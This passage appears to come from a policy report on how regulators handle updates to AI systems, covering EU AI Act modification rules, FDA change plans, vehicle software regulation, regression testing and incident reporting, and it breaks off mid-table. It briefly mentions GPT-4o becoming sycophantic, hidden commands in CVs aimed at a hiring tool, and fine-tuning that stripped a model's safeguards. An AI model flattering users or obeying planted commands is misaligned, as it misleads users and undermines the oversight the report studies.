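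The recital describes this learning as automatic, so a new version that engineers install by hand probably falls outside the exemption. The provider can still rely on the general definition, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment. Neither provision specifies how detailed the plan must be. A provider could write "we may replace the language model from time to time", and the change would then be foreseen, with no reason given to think the tool would still comply afterwards. A sensible rule would count a change as planned only if the first assessment included a test for it and a limit on the result.

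Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, so they will write their own plans and decide whether later changes fit them. CERRE points out that they can also choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start, but fewer later changes will require a new one.

Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a declared plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something different, so the ward system may raise its alarms too late, although nobody has changed it. Probably neither vendor has made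 a substantial modification.

### Who is responsible for a modified system

Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the duties that involves. The retailer in CERRE's example would have to carry out a conformity assessment of software it bought. A company also becomes a provider if it uses a system that is not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, to build a tool for ranking job applicants.

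The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the EU's July 2026 amendment, it must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, suppliers of components for high-risk systems have a separate duty, without this exemption, to agree on what help they will give. CERRE therefore finds it unclear whether a chatbot developer that forbids high-risk uses can refuse all help.

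A company could become a provider without deciding to. Suppose it gives all its staff a general AI assistant, and people in HR use it to summarise CVs, then some ask it to compare candidates' experience and degrees. CERRE considers it uncertain when this becomes a high-risk use. An AI agent with access to the company's files might also start comparing candidates by itself while carrying out a broader instruction. If the threshold were low, many ordinary employers would become providers and take on duties written for software companies.

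### The grace period for existing products

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start can stay there without an assessment as long as their design does not change significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling more units of the same type and model.

This rule is reasonable for a machine that a factory builds in batches, but stranger for online software that has thousands of customers and that its provider alters every month. The preamble says in one place that the design must remain "unchanged" and in another that only a "significant change" ends the exemption. It does not say whether a significant change in design is the same as a substantial modification.

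The grace period also gives providers a reason not to change old designs. A hiring firm that releases its tool in November 2027, just before the rules start, could avoid the requirements for years, but would lose the exemption if it redesigned the tool to make it fairer. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption quickly for many AI products, if someone notices the updates. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for systems sold to private employers.

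### Modified general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no first conformity assessment to compare a new version with, so the Commission judges modifications by computing power. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25.

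A company that modifies a model often does not know how much computation was used to train the original and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company whose modification exceeds the threshold takes on duties for that modification, such as documenting the additional training data. The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

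The criterion is easy to apply if the figures are available, but it measures the amount of training rather than how much the model's behavior changed. In the 2024 study described earlier, training on ten examples removed most of a model's safeguards, and this was far less than a third of the model's original training. The criterion also does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions the guidelines treat as part of the same model's lifecycle.

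The EU's Code of Practice fills much of that gap for developers that sign it. They must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and the discovery that the original tests were unreliable. A developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing a change that triggers an update. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed.

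These triggers depend on the argument for a model's safety, so they cover both new models and new ways of misusing an unchanged one. But the developer who made that argument also decides whether it still holds.

### How the FDA approves future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier version of the plan with two parts, one listing the expected changes and the other describing the method for making them. The FDA's current guidance for AI divides the plan into three parts.

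The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker plans, and states whether they will happen automatically or by hand and whether every device will receive the same update. The FDA wants a limited number of changes that the maker can verify, and they must keep the device within its intended use.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test each change and deliver updates to users. The maker writes the pass marks for the tests into the protocol before it knows how the new version will perform, so it can't lower them to suit a disappointing result.

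The *impact assessment* compares the modified device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also has to consider the changes together, since two modifications that are harmless alone may interact badly.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Suppose the plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects at least as many real emergencies in a test on fresh data from several hospitals. A version that halves the false alarms and passes the test can be released immediately, with updated information for users. If the maker also finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes in advance, it must file a new submission before offering that feature, because the plan covers only improvements to detection.

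The agency highlighted an early use of such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

The FDA reviews the plan before the maker can use it, which is the main advantage over a self-assessed plan in the EU. The maker still runs the later tests itself, and the arrangement works best for changes a company can predict. For example, a hiring firm's 2024 plan could hardly have included a suitable test for the AI agents of 2026.

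### How vehicle regulators keep track of software

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, instead regulates vehicle makers' processes for updating software. It applies to makers in countries that use the regulation, including those of the EU. Each maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its *software update management system*. To get one, it must show that it can identify which vehicles an update is for, check that the update is compatible with their other parts, and keep records of every version. It must also be able to determine whether an update affects safety or anything an authority has approved.

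Many updates affect neither, and the maker can release these through its certified process. If an update affects an approved function, the maker must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. If an update over the internet fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or to a safe state.

The regulation also provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, which links a vehicle's software to a particular approval. The "X" stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so the identifier for steering, which Regulation No. 79 covers, is R79SWIN. If a maker changes its lane-keeping software in a way that requires an extended approval, it must also change the identifier. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and check which approval applies.

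AI regulation has no equivalent of the RXSWIN, even though outsiders cannot verify which version of a model the main developers are serving. A similar identifier would only partly solve this. The carmaker assigns the RXSWIN and need not change it for updates that don't affect the approval, so two cars with the same identifier can run slightly different software. A hash would reveal any difference in the software, but not whether the difference matters.

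The FDA's plan and the UN regulation could work together. The FDA's plan specifies which changes to one product are acceptable and how to test them, and the UN regulation requires a check that the company can manage updates and keep track of what it has installed where. A provider that releases a new version of a high-risk AI system every week needs both.

### Five changes under three sets of rules

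The table gives the likely treatment of five changes to the hiring tool, the intensive-care alarm and the lane-keeping software. The facts of a particular case could alter any of these answers.

| Change | EU AI Act: hiring tool | FDA: intensive-care alarm | UN Regulation No. 156: lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | Maintenance, if compliance is unaffected | Usually no new submission | Certified update process, same identifier |
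| New instructions or settings | New assessment if unplanned and compliance or purpose is affected | Allowed if the plan covers it, otherwise depends on the effect | Back to the authority if an approved function is affected |
| Replaced base model | Probably a new assessment, unless planned | Probably a new submission, unless the plan covers it | Probably an extended approval and a new identifier |
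| New tool or function | New assessment if it affects oversight or purpose | New submission if it goes beyond the plan and could significantly affect safety | Back to the authority if an approved function is affected |
| Continued learning | Exempt within limits set at the first assessment | Allowed if the plan covers automatic changes | No special exemption |

Even the security fix needs some testing. A filter that blocks hidden commands in CVs might also reject innocent CVs with unusual formatting, and it might reject more from some countries than from others. The provider can classify the fix as maintenance only after checking for both problems.

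The size of a change to a system's instructions is a poor guide to whether the system needs a new assessment. The firm in the earlier example needed only one sentence to make its tool favour unbroken employment, but the tool would probably need a new assessment because the change could affect women.

A new tool can reduce the human oversight that the Act requires, even if the system's rankings are as accurate as before. If the firm lets its software send rejection emails automatically, a recruiter can no longer correct a bad ranking before the email goes out.

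Continued learning is difficult when several parties change the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates this with a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak among older people, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but clinicians find that its explanations have become useless. Ferrario would treat it as a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes, because the original assessment covered more than accuracy.

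AI agents may learn less visibly, by storing memories or adjusting their plans in response to results. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That seems right, because a provider that cannot reconstruct what changed cannot show that the change stayed within its plan.

### Why the line is hard to apply

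A provider often has to test a change to find out whether it affects compliance, so it may do much of a new assessment just to learn whether it needs one. This matters little to a firm that assesses itself. For a face-recognition company whose system is assessed by a notified body, a wrong guess could mean either weeks of unnecessary delay or an illegal release.

Developers often test an update by giving it to a small share of users and comparing the results with the old version's. Under the AI Act, this could count as research on the new version or as release of a modified system. The exemption for research and development before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act allows such tests of high-risk systems under separate rules, which require a testing plan, registration, informed consent and other safeguards. Few firms would go through this for a weekly update,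 so the Commission could help by settling in its guidelines when a limited trial counts as a release.

The company responsible for a system may also be unaware of a change. In the earlier example, the developer replaced the model behind the hiring tool on 12 April without the firm's knowledge. The definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on who made the change, so the firm could need a new assessment of a tool it believes is unchanged. The Act requires written agreements between providers and their suppliers, and a cautious firm would insist that these include advance notice of changes. A customer may also modify a system without the original provider's knowledge, and CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the provider.

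Companies may also design changes to fall just short of requiring a new assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines ways of following the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A deployer might rewrite a system's instructions instead of fine-tuning the model, then argue that the technical change is too small to be substantial. A provider might define its product's purpose very narrowly, so that customers who use it more widely become providers themselves. Developers could also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones to stay below computing thresholds. These are predictions, since the law was too new for many documented cases.

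The argument about instructions should fail, because the EU's definition depends on a change's effect, not on the technique. But a firm that assesses itself may never have to make the argument to anyone. Splitting a large change into ten small ones is harder to stop, even with an honest assessor, because each may have little effect. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. It also worries about the cost, but a yearly comparison with the last fully assessed version seems a modest burden for a high-risk system.

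### What else could trigger a new assessment

A regulator could list the components that matter, such as the base model, the standing instructions and the safety filters, and require a check whenever one of them changes. The provider would know before testing that a check was required, and an auditor could verify the changes with hashes. However, this rule would produce many false alarms, as with the OpenAI fingerprints described earlier. It would also not have required a check when the warehouse applicants arrived, because their arrival changed nothing inside the hiring tool.

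A trigger based on capability would require a new assessment when a model becomes able to do something significantly more dangerous or to work much more independently. This suits general-purpose models better than a trigger based on computing power does, because a modification that takes little computing power can have a large effect. It is less useful for a hiring tool, which can become more biased without becoming more capable.

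Measured behaviour is closer to what the law is trying to protect. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers define a set of measures at the first assessment, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. If m(t) is the list of results at time t, a rule L assigns the results to one of several levels:

T(t) = L(m(t))

A change of level would be a reason to escalate, for example by reassessing the system or restoring the old version. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the boundaries between levels are 68% and 90%. A fall from 95% to 91% leaves the system at the top level, while a fall from 91% to 89% moves it down. Changes within a level can still matter to users, so they add separate thresholds for telling people about them.

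Such a rule would catch a harmful change whatever its cause, including a change in who uses the system. But the provider would choose the measures and boundaries unless a standard fixed them, and a system could get worse in a way that nobody measured, as GPT-4o did when it became sycophantic. The trigger also needs a margin for error, because an unchanged system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would score below a 90% boundary in about half of all 400-case tests.

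A combination of triggers would probably work better than any single one. A change to a listed component would trigger a short, fixed set of tests, and only a poor result would require the full assessment. Providers could make frequent changes under a plan with pass marks, once an outsider had approved it. Regular measurements on real cases would cover changes that begin outside the system. The short tests would have to be cheap enough to run on every release and broad enough to detect unexpected damage, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

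## Retesting an updated system

Engineers call an update a *regression* if it makes the system worse. A tester could look for one by repeating the whole assessment, but that is slow, and much of the earlier evidence may still be valid.

### What a tester can keep

Suppose a developer replaces the language model behind the hiring tool and nothing else changes.

| Evidence from the first assessment | After the new model arrives |
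|---|---|
| Test applications, with the markers' judgements | Keep, unless they have leaked to the developer or applicants have changed |
| Records of how the firm tests and approves changes | Keep, if the firm still works that way |
| The old version's answers | Keep, as a baseline for comparison |
| Results on accuracy and bias | Redo |
| Results for filters that check the model's output | Redo, because the output is different |
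| Study of how often recruiters catch the tool's mistakes | Redo, if the new model makes different kinds of mistake |

The old scores are at best a prediction of how the new model will do. Under Reynolds's test for extending a result, the tester needs separate evidence that the change doesn't matter. Such predictions can be badly wrong. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests hypotheses, whose rate of reporting nonexistent effects was meant to stay at or below 10%. On one benchmark, that rate was 8.2% when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% when it ran on Claude Haiku 3.5.

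A firm can sometimes build a system whose test results stay valid when the model changes. Sun and colleagues describe an agent whose language model only chooses among a fixed set of calculations, each done by ordinary code. The tester counts an error whenever any of those calculations would have produced one. This gives an upper limit on the error rate for any model, so the firm can change models without a new test as long as the set of calculations stays the same. The limit overstates the likely error rate, and the approach does not work for a chatbot, because the model writes the answer itself.

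In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's current parameters in which every setting still meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If training would take the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back inside. The updated model then still meets the requirement, with high probability, whatever data the developer used for the update.

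The method was tested on small image-recognition benchmarks and on fine-tuning tasks such as detecting hate speech. The guarantee covers only the requirement the developer chose, so a model certified for accuracy could still become less fair. It also can't cover a switch to a different model with different parameters. For most updates to commercial language models, someone still has to run the new version and grade its answers.

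### Marking only the disagreements

Marking is often the expensive part of retesting. In *Pay Only for Disagreement* (September 2026), Balachandran reduces the amount of marking by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and asking people to mark only the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose the hiring tool decides whether to shortlist each applicant, and the two versions disagree on 5% of applications. On the other 95% they give the same answer, so they are either both right or both wrong. Let b be the share of all applications on which only the old version is right, and c the share on which only the new one is. The error rate changes by b − c. Since b and c together cannot exceed the disagreement rate ρ,

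|b − c| ≤ ρ

The new version can be at most five percentage points worse than the old one, a limit that can be found without marking any applications. If the versions disagreed on clearly less than 1% of applications and the regulator tolerated a loss of one percentage point, the update could pass with no marking.

At 5% disagreement, some marking is necessary. The disagreements make up a twentieth of the cases, so to know the overall change to within one point, the tester needs to know the balance of better and worse answers among them only to within 20 points. The number of cases to mark grows with the inverse square of the precision, which gives 1/0.2², or 25. In general, with a tolerance of ε, it is

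ρ²/ε² = 0.05²/0.01² = 25

A tester who marked applications at random would need to mark about 500 to come across 25 disagreements, which matches the formula for that method:

ρ/ε² = 0.05/0.01² = 500

Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so a real test needs many more marked cases. The useful part is their ratio, 20 to 1. Balachandran also proves that no equally reliable method can use far fewer marked cases than the first formula gives.

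The experiments used 785 pairs of old and new models that sort text, documents or images into categories. Some updates were routine, such as retraining a model or storing its parameters with fewer digits, and others deliberately damaged the model. Of 1,672 audits of harmless updates, meaning those within the tolerance of one percentage point, 56% finished without a single label (a person's judgement of the right answer). The 163 audits in which the two versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen cases.

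The method was also good at finding harmful updates. When an update made a model at least two points worse, the audit raised an alarm within 5,000 cases in 651 of 660 runs. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the new version was no worse. One harmful update, a form of compression that an engineer might have expected to be safe, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

These results come from small models, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. Most of the harmless updates also changed hardly any answers, which explains much of the 56%. When Balachandran fine-tuned real language models, the old and new versions disagreed on as many as 31% of cases. Replacing the model behind a product would therefore probably require a lot of marking.

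The method also does not cover open-ended answers that people judge for quality. Two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently, so nearly everything would count as a disagreement and the saving would disappear. The method would therefore suit the hiring tool's shortlist decisions but not its written explanations of them.

Somebody also has to keep the old version running, and a firm that rents its model depends on the developer to do so. The tester must decide which disagreements to label before knowing which version was right. If it labels an application because the applicant complained, the sample is biased and the guarantee no longer holds. The comparison measures an average unless the tester audits each group of applicants separately, which takes more labels.

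### How permitted losses add up

A one-point loss in accuracy may be acceptable once, but ten updates that are each one point worse than the version before can lower accuracy from 95% to 85%, even though every update passed its test.

Regulators may approve a new drug because it is not much worse than an existing one, and the new drug may then become the standard for the next. Statisticians call the gradual decline that can result "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) warn that the risk is greater for software, because a company can update it much more quickly and easily than a drug.

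The researchers simulated software that detects a disease, and tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could pass if it improved one measure and worsened the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, the company kept proposing versions that were slightly better on one measure and worse by twice as much on the other, alternating which measure improved. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average final result, which was almost identical for sensitivity and specificity.

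| What each update had to match | Steadily worse proposals (started at 79%) | Mixed proposals (started at 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update with the original prevented most of the decline in the first simulation. However, once the software had improved, this rule allowed its performance to fall back towards the original level. Feng and colleagues therefore require a new version to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, which worked well in both cases. In a further simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, the stricter rule reached almost the same final accuracy as the looser rules but took longer.

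US medical device rules already require a similar comparison with the original version. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device has changed under a predetermined change control plan, the maker must compare its own device with the version that existed before those changes. RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory specialists, quotes this rule from FDA guidance that the agency later reissued as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

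The simplest protection for a hiring tool would be a single tolerance for the total loss since the last full assessment. The firm would have to keep the assessed version, or at least its answers, for as long as the tolerance applied. The comparison gets harder to interpret if the applicants change in the meantime. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier controls on bio-creep work only if the distribution of the data stays the same.

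Balachandran also offers a guarantee for a whole series of updates, which limits the chance that any verdict in the series is wrong. Balachandran describes this as ruling out bio-creep, but ten correct verdicts that each allow a loss of just under one point still allow a total loss of almost ten points.

### Passing by trying again

Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. In the 400-trial test described earlier, a hiring tool that fails on exactly 5% of applications should not pass, but has a 1.9% chance of doing so. If each attempt has the same independent chance η of a false pass, the chance of at least one in G attempts is

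1 − (1 − η)^G

With η at 1.9%, that probability is about 17% after ten attempts and 62% after 50. A firm may submit 50 versions in good faith, each with a small change it expects to help.

Reusing test cases makes matters worse, because engineers learn from each result. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that copies the right decision for every stored test case and gets everything else wrong, yet would pass every time. Using new cases prevents this, but the chance of a lucky pass still grows with each attempt.

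A regulator can control that growth with an *error budget*, a limit on the risk of false passes across a whole series of tests. deVadoss simulated systems that applied for certification 24 times, with a 400-trial test each time. In 70% of the attempts the system was acceptable and failed on 2% of cases. In the rest, it was exactly at the 5% limit and should not have passed. The simulation compared three budgets, each starting from a 5% risk:

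| Error budget | Chance of at least one false pass | Acceptable systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk at each attempt | 1% | 21% |
| Permit the same risk every time | 23% | 94% |
| Spend the budget on tests and earn some back with each pass | 34% | 92% |

Halving almost eliminates false passes, but it also rejects most good systems. By the fifteenth attempt, a system can fail at most two of the 400 cases and still pass, while a good system would fail eight on average.

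The third budget, *alpha-investing*, is meant to limit the share of approvals that are wrong. It did so here, with about 3% wrong, but permitting the same risk every time did slightly better on all counts because most systems in the simulation were good. They kept passing and earning budget, which made later tests more lenient. If most applicants were bad, the budget would run down and the tests would become stricter, whereas a fixed risk would let the share of wrong approvals climb. Alpha-investing is therefore more useful to a regulator that doesn't know how good the applicants are.

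The false passes are also less alarming because the bad systems were only just unacceptable. When deVadoss made the bad systems fail on 8% of cases, false passes almost disappeared under all three budgets. The data are again synthetic, so the comparison between the budgets matters more than the exact percentages.

Halving is also stricter than necessary. Sun and colleagues give the rth test a share of the budget proportional to 1/r², and the shares still add up to a fixed total. The 24th test then gets about one part in 950 of the budget, compared with about one part in 17 million under halving. With a longer test of 1,600 trials, a tool that fails on 2% of applications would still have a more than 99% chance of passing. A regulator could therefore keep the risk low over many updates without shutting out good systems, if somebody pays for the extra trials.

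A provider could also escape any budget by registering the same tool as several products. deVadoss suggests one budget for the whole firm, which the firm would divide among its products. This works only if the regulator knows which products belong to which firm.

### Updates that only look better

Even a single update can pass by luck if the developer chose it from many candidates. The version with the best score is often a good one that also happened to suit the test data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, October 2026) measures how often this happens and proposes a gate to block such updates.

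Developers usually accept any update that improves the score on the validation data, the examples they use to compare candidates. BRIDGE splits these examples into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, which allows for chance, is above a minimum set in advance.

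The clinical part of the study used existing records for 12 tasks from six sources, including screening mammograms, intensive-care admissions and health surveys. Sunaryono ran each task 200 times and checked every accepted update on patients whose data had not been used in the decision. Of the updates that the usual practice accepted, 20.0% brought no improvement on these patients. All 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted were improvements.

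The difference was not statistically significant across the six sources (p = 0.17), because the useless updates came from only two of them. The run was also a retest with a different measure of success, after an earlier run on the same tasks failed the study's own criterion. A simpler method, which sets aside some of the data only for judging, also let through no useless updates on these tasks, though it accepted fewer updates in total. The main lesson is probably that developers should choose and judge an update with separate data, whichever gate they use.

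The results also depend on the measure of improvement, which treated one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. The updates accepted under this measure raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 correct flags and 197 false alarms. Part of the gain came from correcting a starting model that had not been set up for this trade-off. A hospital without the staff to follow up four times as many patients might reasonably reject an update that the gate accepted.

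Across the study's five datasets, between 38% and 64% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less were useless, compared with at most 4% of those with an apparent gain above two points. An assessor should therefore be sceptical when a provider justifies an update with a very small improvement.

### What automation speeds up

Software teams already run automated test suites whenever they change their code, and Chishti and colleagues propose doing the same when a language model changes. The firm using the model writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. Because each group has its own threshold, high scores in other groups can't offset a serious failure. For a coding assistant, the rules might be that at least 95% of database programs pass their tests, every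 structured file has the right format, and no program contains a known security flaw.

In a small trial with 25 prompts and several versions of Claude, login and database code mostly stayed reliable across versions, while structured files often broke. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The developer may have changed something, but the failure could also be chance, since the researchers ran each prompt only three to five times. They did not know how many runs would be enough, and they set their thresholds by intuition.

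Much more of the testing can be automated when the correct answer is known in advance. Sun and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten rounds of changes to two data-analysis agents. One agent judged whether the body absorbs two drug products in the same way, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Before accepting each new version, an automated validator froze it and ran it on newly simulated data that contained no real effect, so any positive result was an error.

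The agents were supposed to make such errors at most 5% of the time. Without this procedure, error rates reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With it, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents had 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that an ideal choice of safe updates would have given them. People didn't have to mark anything, but they had to specify realistic situations to simulate and add more whenever an update used a new kind of information. Simulating job applicants whose true suitability was known would be much harder.

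When there is no answer key, another AI model can mark the answers, but then somebody has to test that model too. In Balachandran's safer method, an AI judge picks out the disagreements that look most suspicious, and people mark them. The calculation corrects for how likely the judge was to pick each case, so a poor judge wastes people's time but doesn't make the result invalid. In the experiments, however, using a judge saved few labels beyond those the comparison had already saved.

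A test suite can run every known attack against each release within hours, but it cannot include attacks that nobody has discovered. AI tools can help search for new attacks, but specialists still have to decide which ones are dangerous and how to test for them. Specialists are also needed when a system gains new abilities. For the spoken interviews mentioned earlier, someone who understands both interviewing and discrimination law would have to decide what a fair interview looks like before software could check for one. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, expert testers came closer than the automated evaluations to detecting its sycophancy.

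Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could comprehensively review medical software every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. That interval may suit software with a single narrow purpose. A general-purpose model can gain several new abilities in two years, so it would need expert reviews more often, and an extra one whenever it gains an ability that existing tests do not cover.

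## Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal between tests

Between tests, people use a system that may have changed since its last test. They are protected only if somebody notices a fault, reports it, and corrects the system or takes it out of use. EU law makes the provider responsible for noticing and reporting faults, and lets public authorities intervene.

### What the provider has to watch

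Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring by the provider of a high-risk system. According to SpringLex's *Article 72* (2024), the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Studying this might reveal the problem in CERRE's hospital example, where one vendor's improvement delayed another vendor's alarms.

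The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the 2024 Act's text, records that the Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union justifies the change by saying it gives providers flexibility. This is useful because a lift and a hiring tool produce very different data, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans. The guidance is also due only three months before the rules start for providers of stand-alone systems.

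The amendment postponed the classification rules and requirements for high-risk systems, but not the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Those articles probably bind hardly anyone yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The grace period for older systems also covers monitoring and incident reporting, so a tool it exempts from assessment doesn't need a monitoring plan either.

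### One fault, from first signal to withdrawal

Suppose the hiring firm updates its tool on 1 March 2028, after the rules have started to apply to the tool. The new version misreads Polish vocational certificates and treats applicants who hold them as unqualified. On 15 March the firm's weekly check shows that the share of Polish-speaking applicants on the logistics company's shortlists has halved.

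This is a signal, but not yet an incident, because fewer qualified people may have applied. The firm runs the old version on the same applications, and by 20 March it is fairly sure that the update is the cause. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the firm must report as soon as it has established that the tool probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline can also run from the day the deployer, the firm's customer, becomes aware, so the firm could run out of time if the customer doesn't tell it. The firm can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It sends the report to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred.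 That authority informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights and must take appropriate measures within seven days.

The firm must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a broken lift, that means leaving the broken part in place. A software firm can save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, tell the authorities and restore the previous version the same day. But this firm rents its language model from a developer, and if the developer retires the model version the tool was using, part of the evidence is lost.

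If the firm does nothing, the authority can evaluate the tool itself. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the firm to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. *Article 79* gives the firm at most 15 working days to do so. After that, the authority can ban the tool in its own country, and the ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months.

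The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority demand changes to a system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system passed its original assessment and complies with the Act.

If everyone took the maximum time, about six weeks would pass between awareness and correction. The authority's evaluation would add to that, and the Act sets no time limit for it. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a month would rank nearly 30,000 in those six weeks. The formal procedure is therefore mainly for providers that don't act on their own, and applicants depend much more on how quickly the firm restores its old version.

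The Commission's AI Office receives the incident reports for the systems it supervises. It can inspect companies' premises, order them to give it access and keep data, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they disobey. But if a national authority asks it to look into a system, it can take four months to say whether it will.

### How soon companies must report

California and New York also require incident reports, but only from frontier developers and only about incidents linked to catastrophic risk, so neither state would receive a report about the Polish certificates. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the main reporting deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

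| Law | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
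| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

After three days, a developer may know little more than that something went wrong. An early report is still useful if an authority can warn other companies that run similar models. The EU's system of a quick, incomplete report followed by a full one seems the best compromise.

A reporting deadline matters only if the company agrees that it has had an incident. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on what counts as one by August 2025. Later that year it published a draft with practical examples and a reporting template, and consulted on the draft until 7 November.

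Events in 2026 showed that this matters for general-purpose models too. After hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and by late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of one incident, involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

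### Three speeds of review

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out earlier when their conclusions no longer hold, and call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Under their proposal, auditors would check each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. The table includes an invented finding for each rate of change.

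| What the auditor checks | When | A finding, and what would end it |
|---|---|---|
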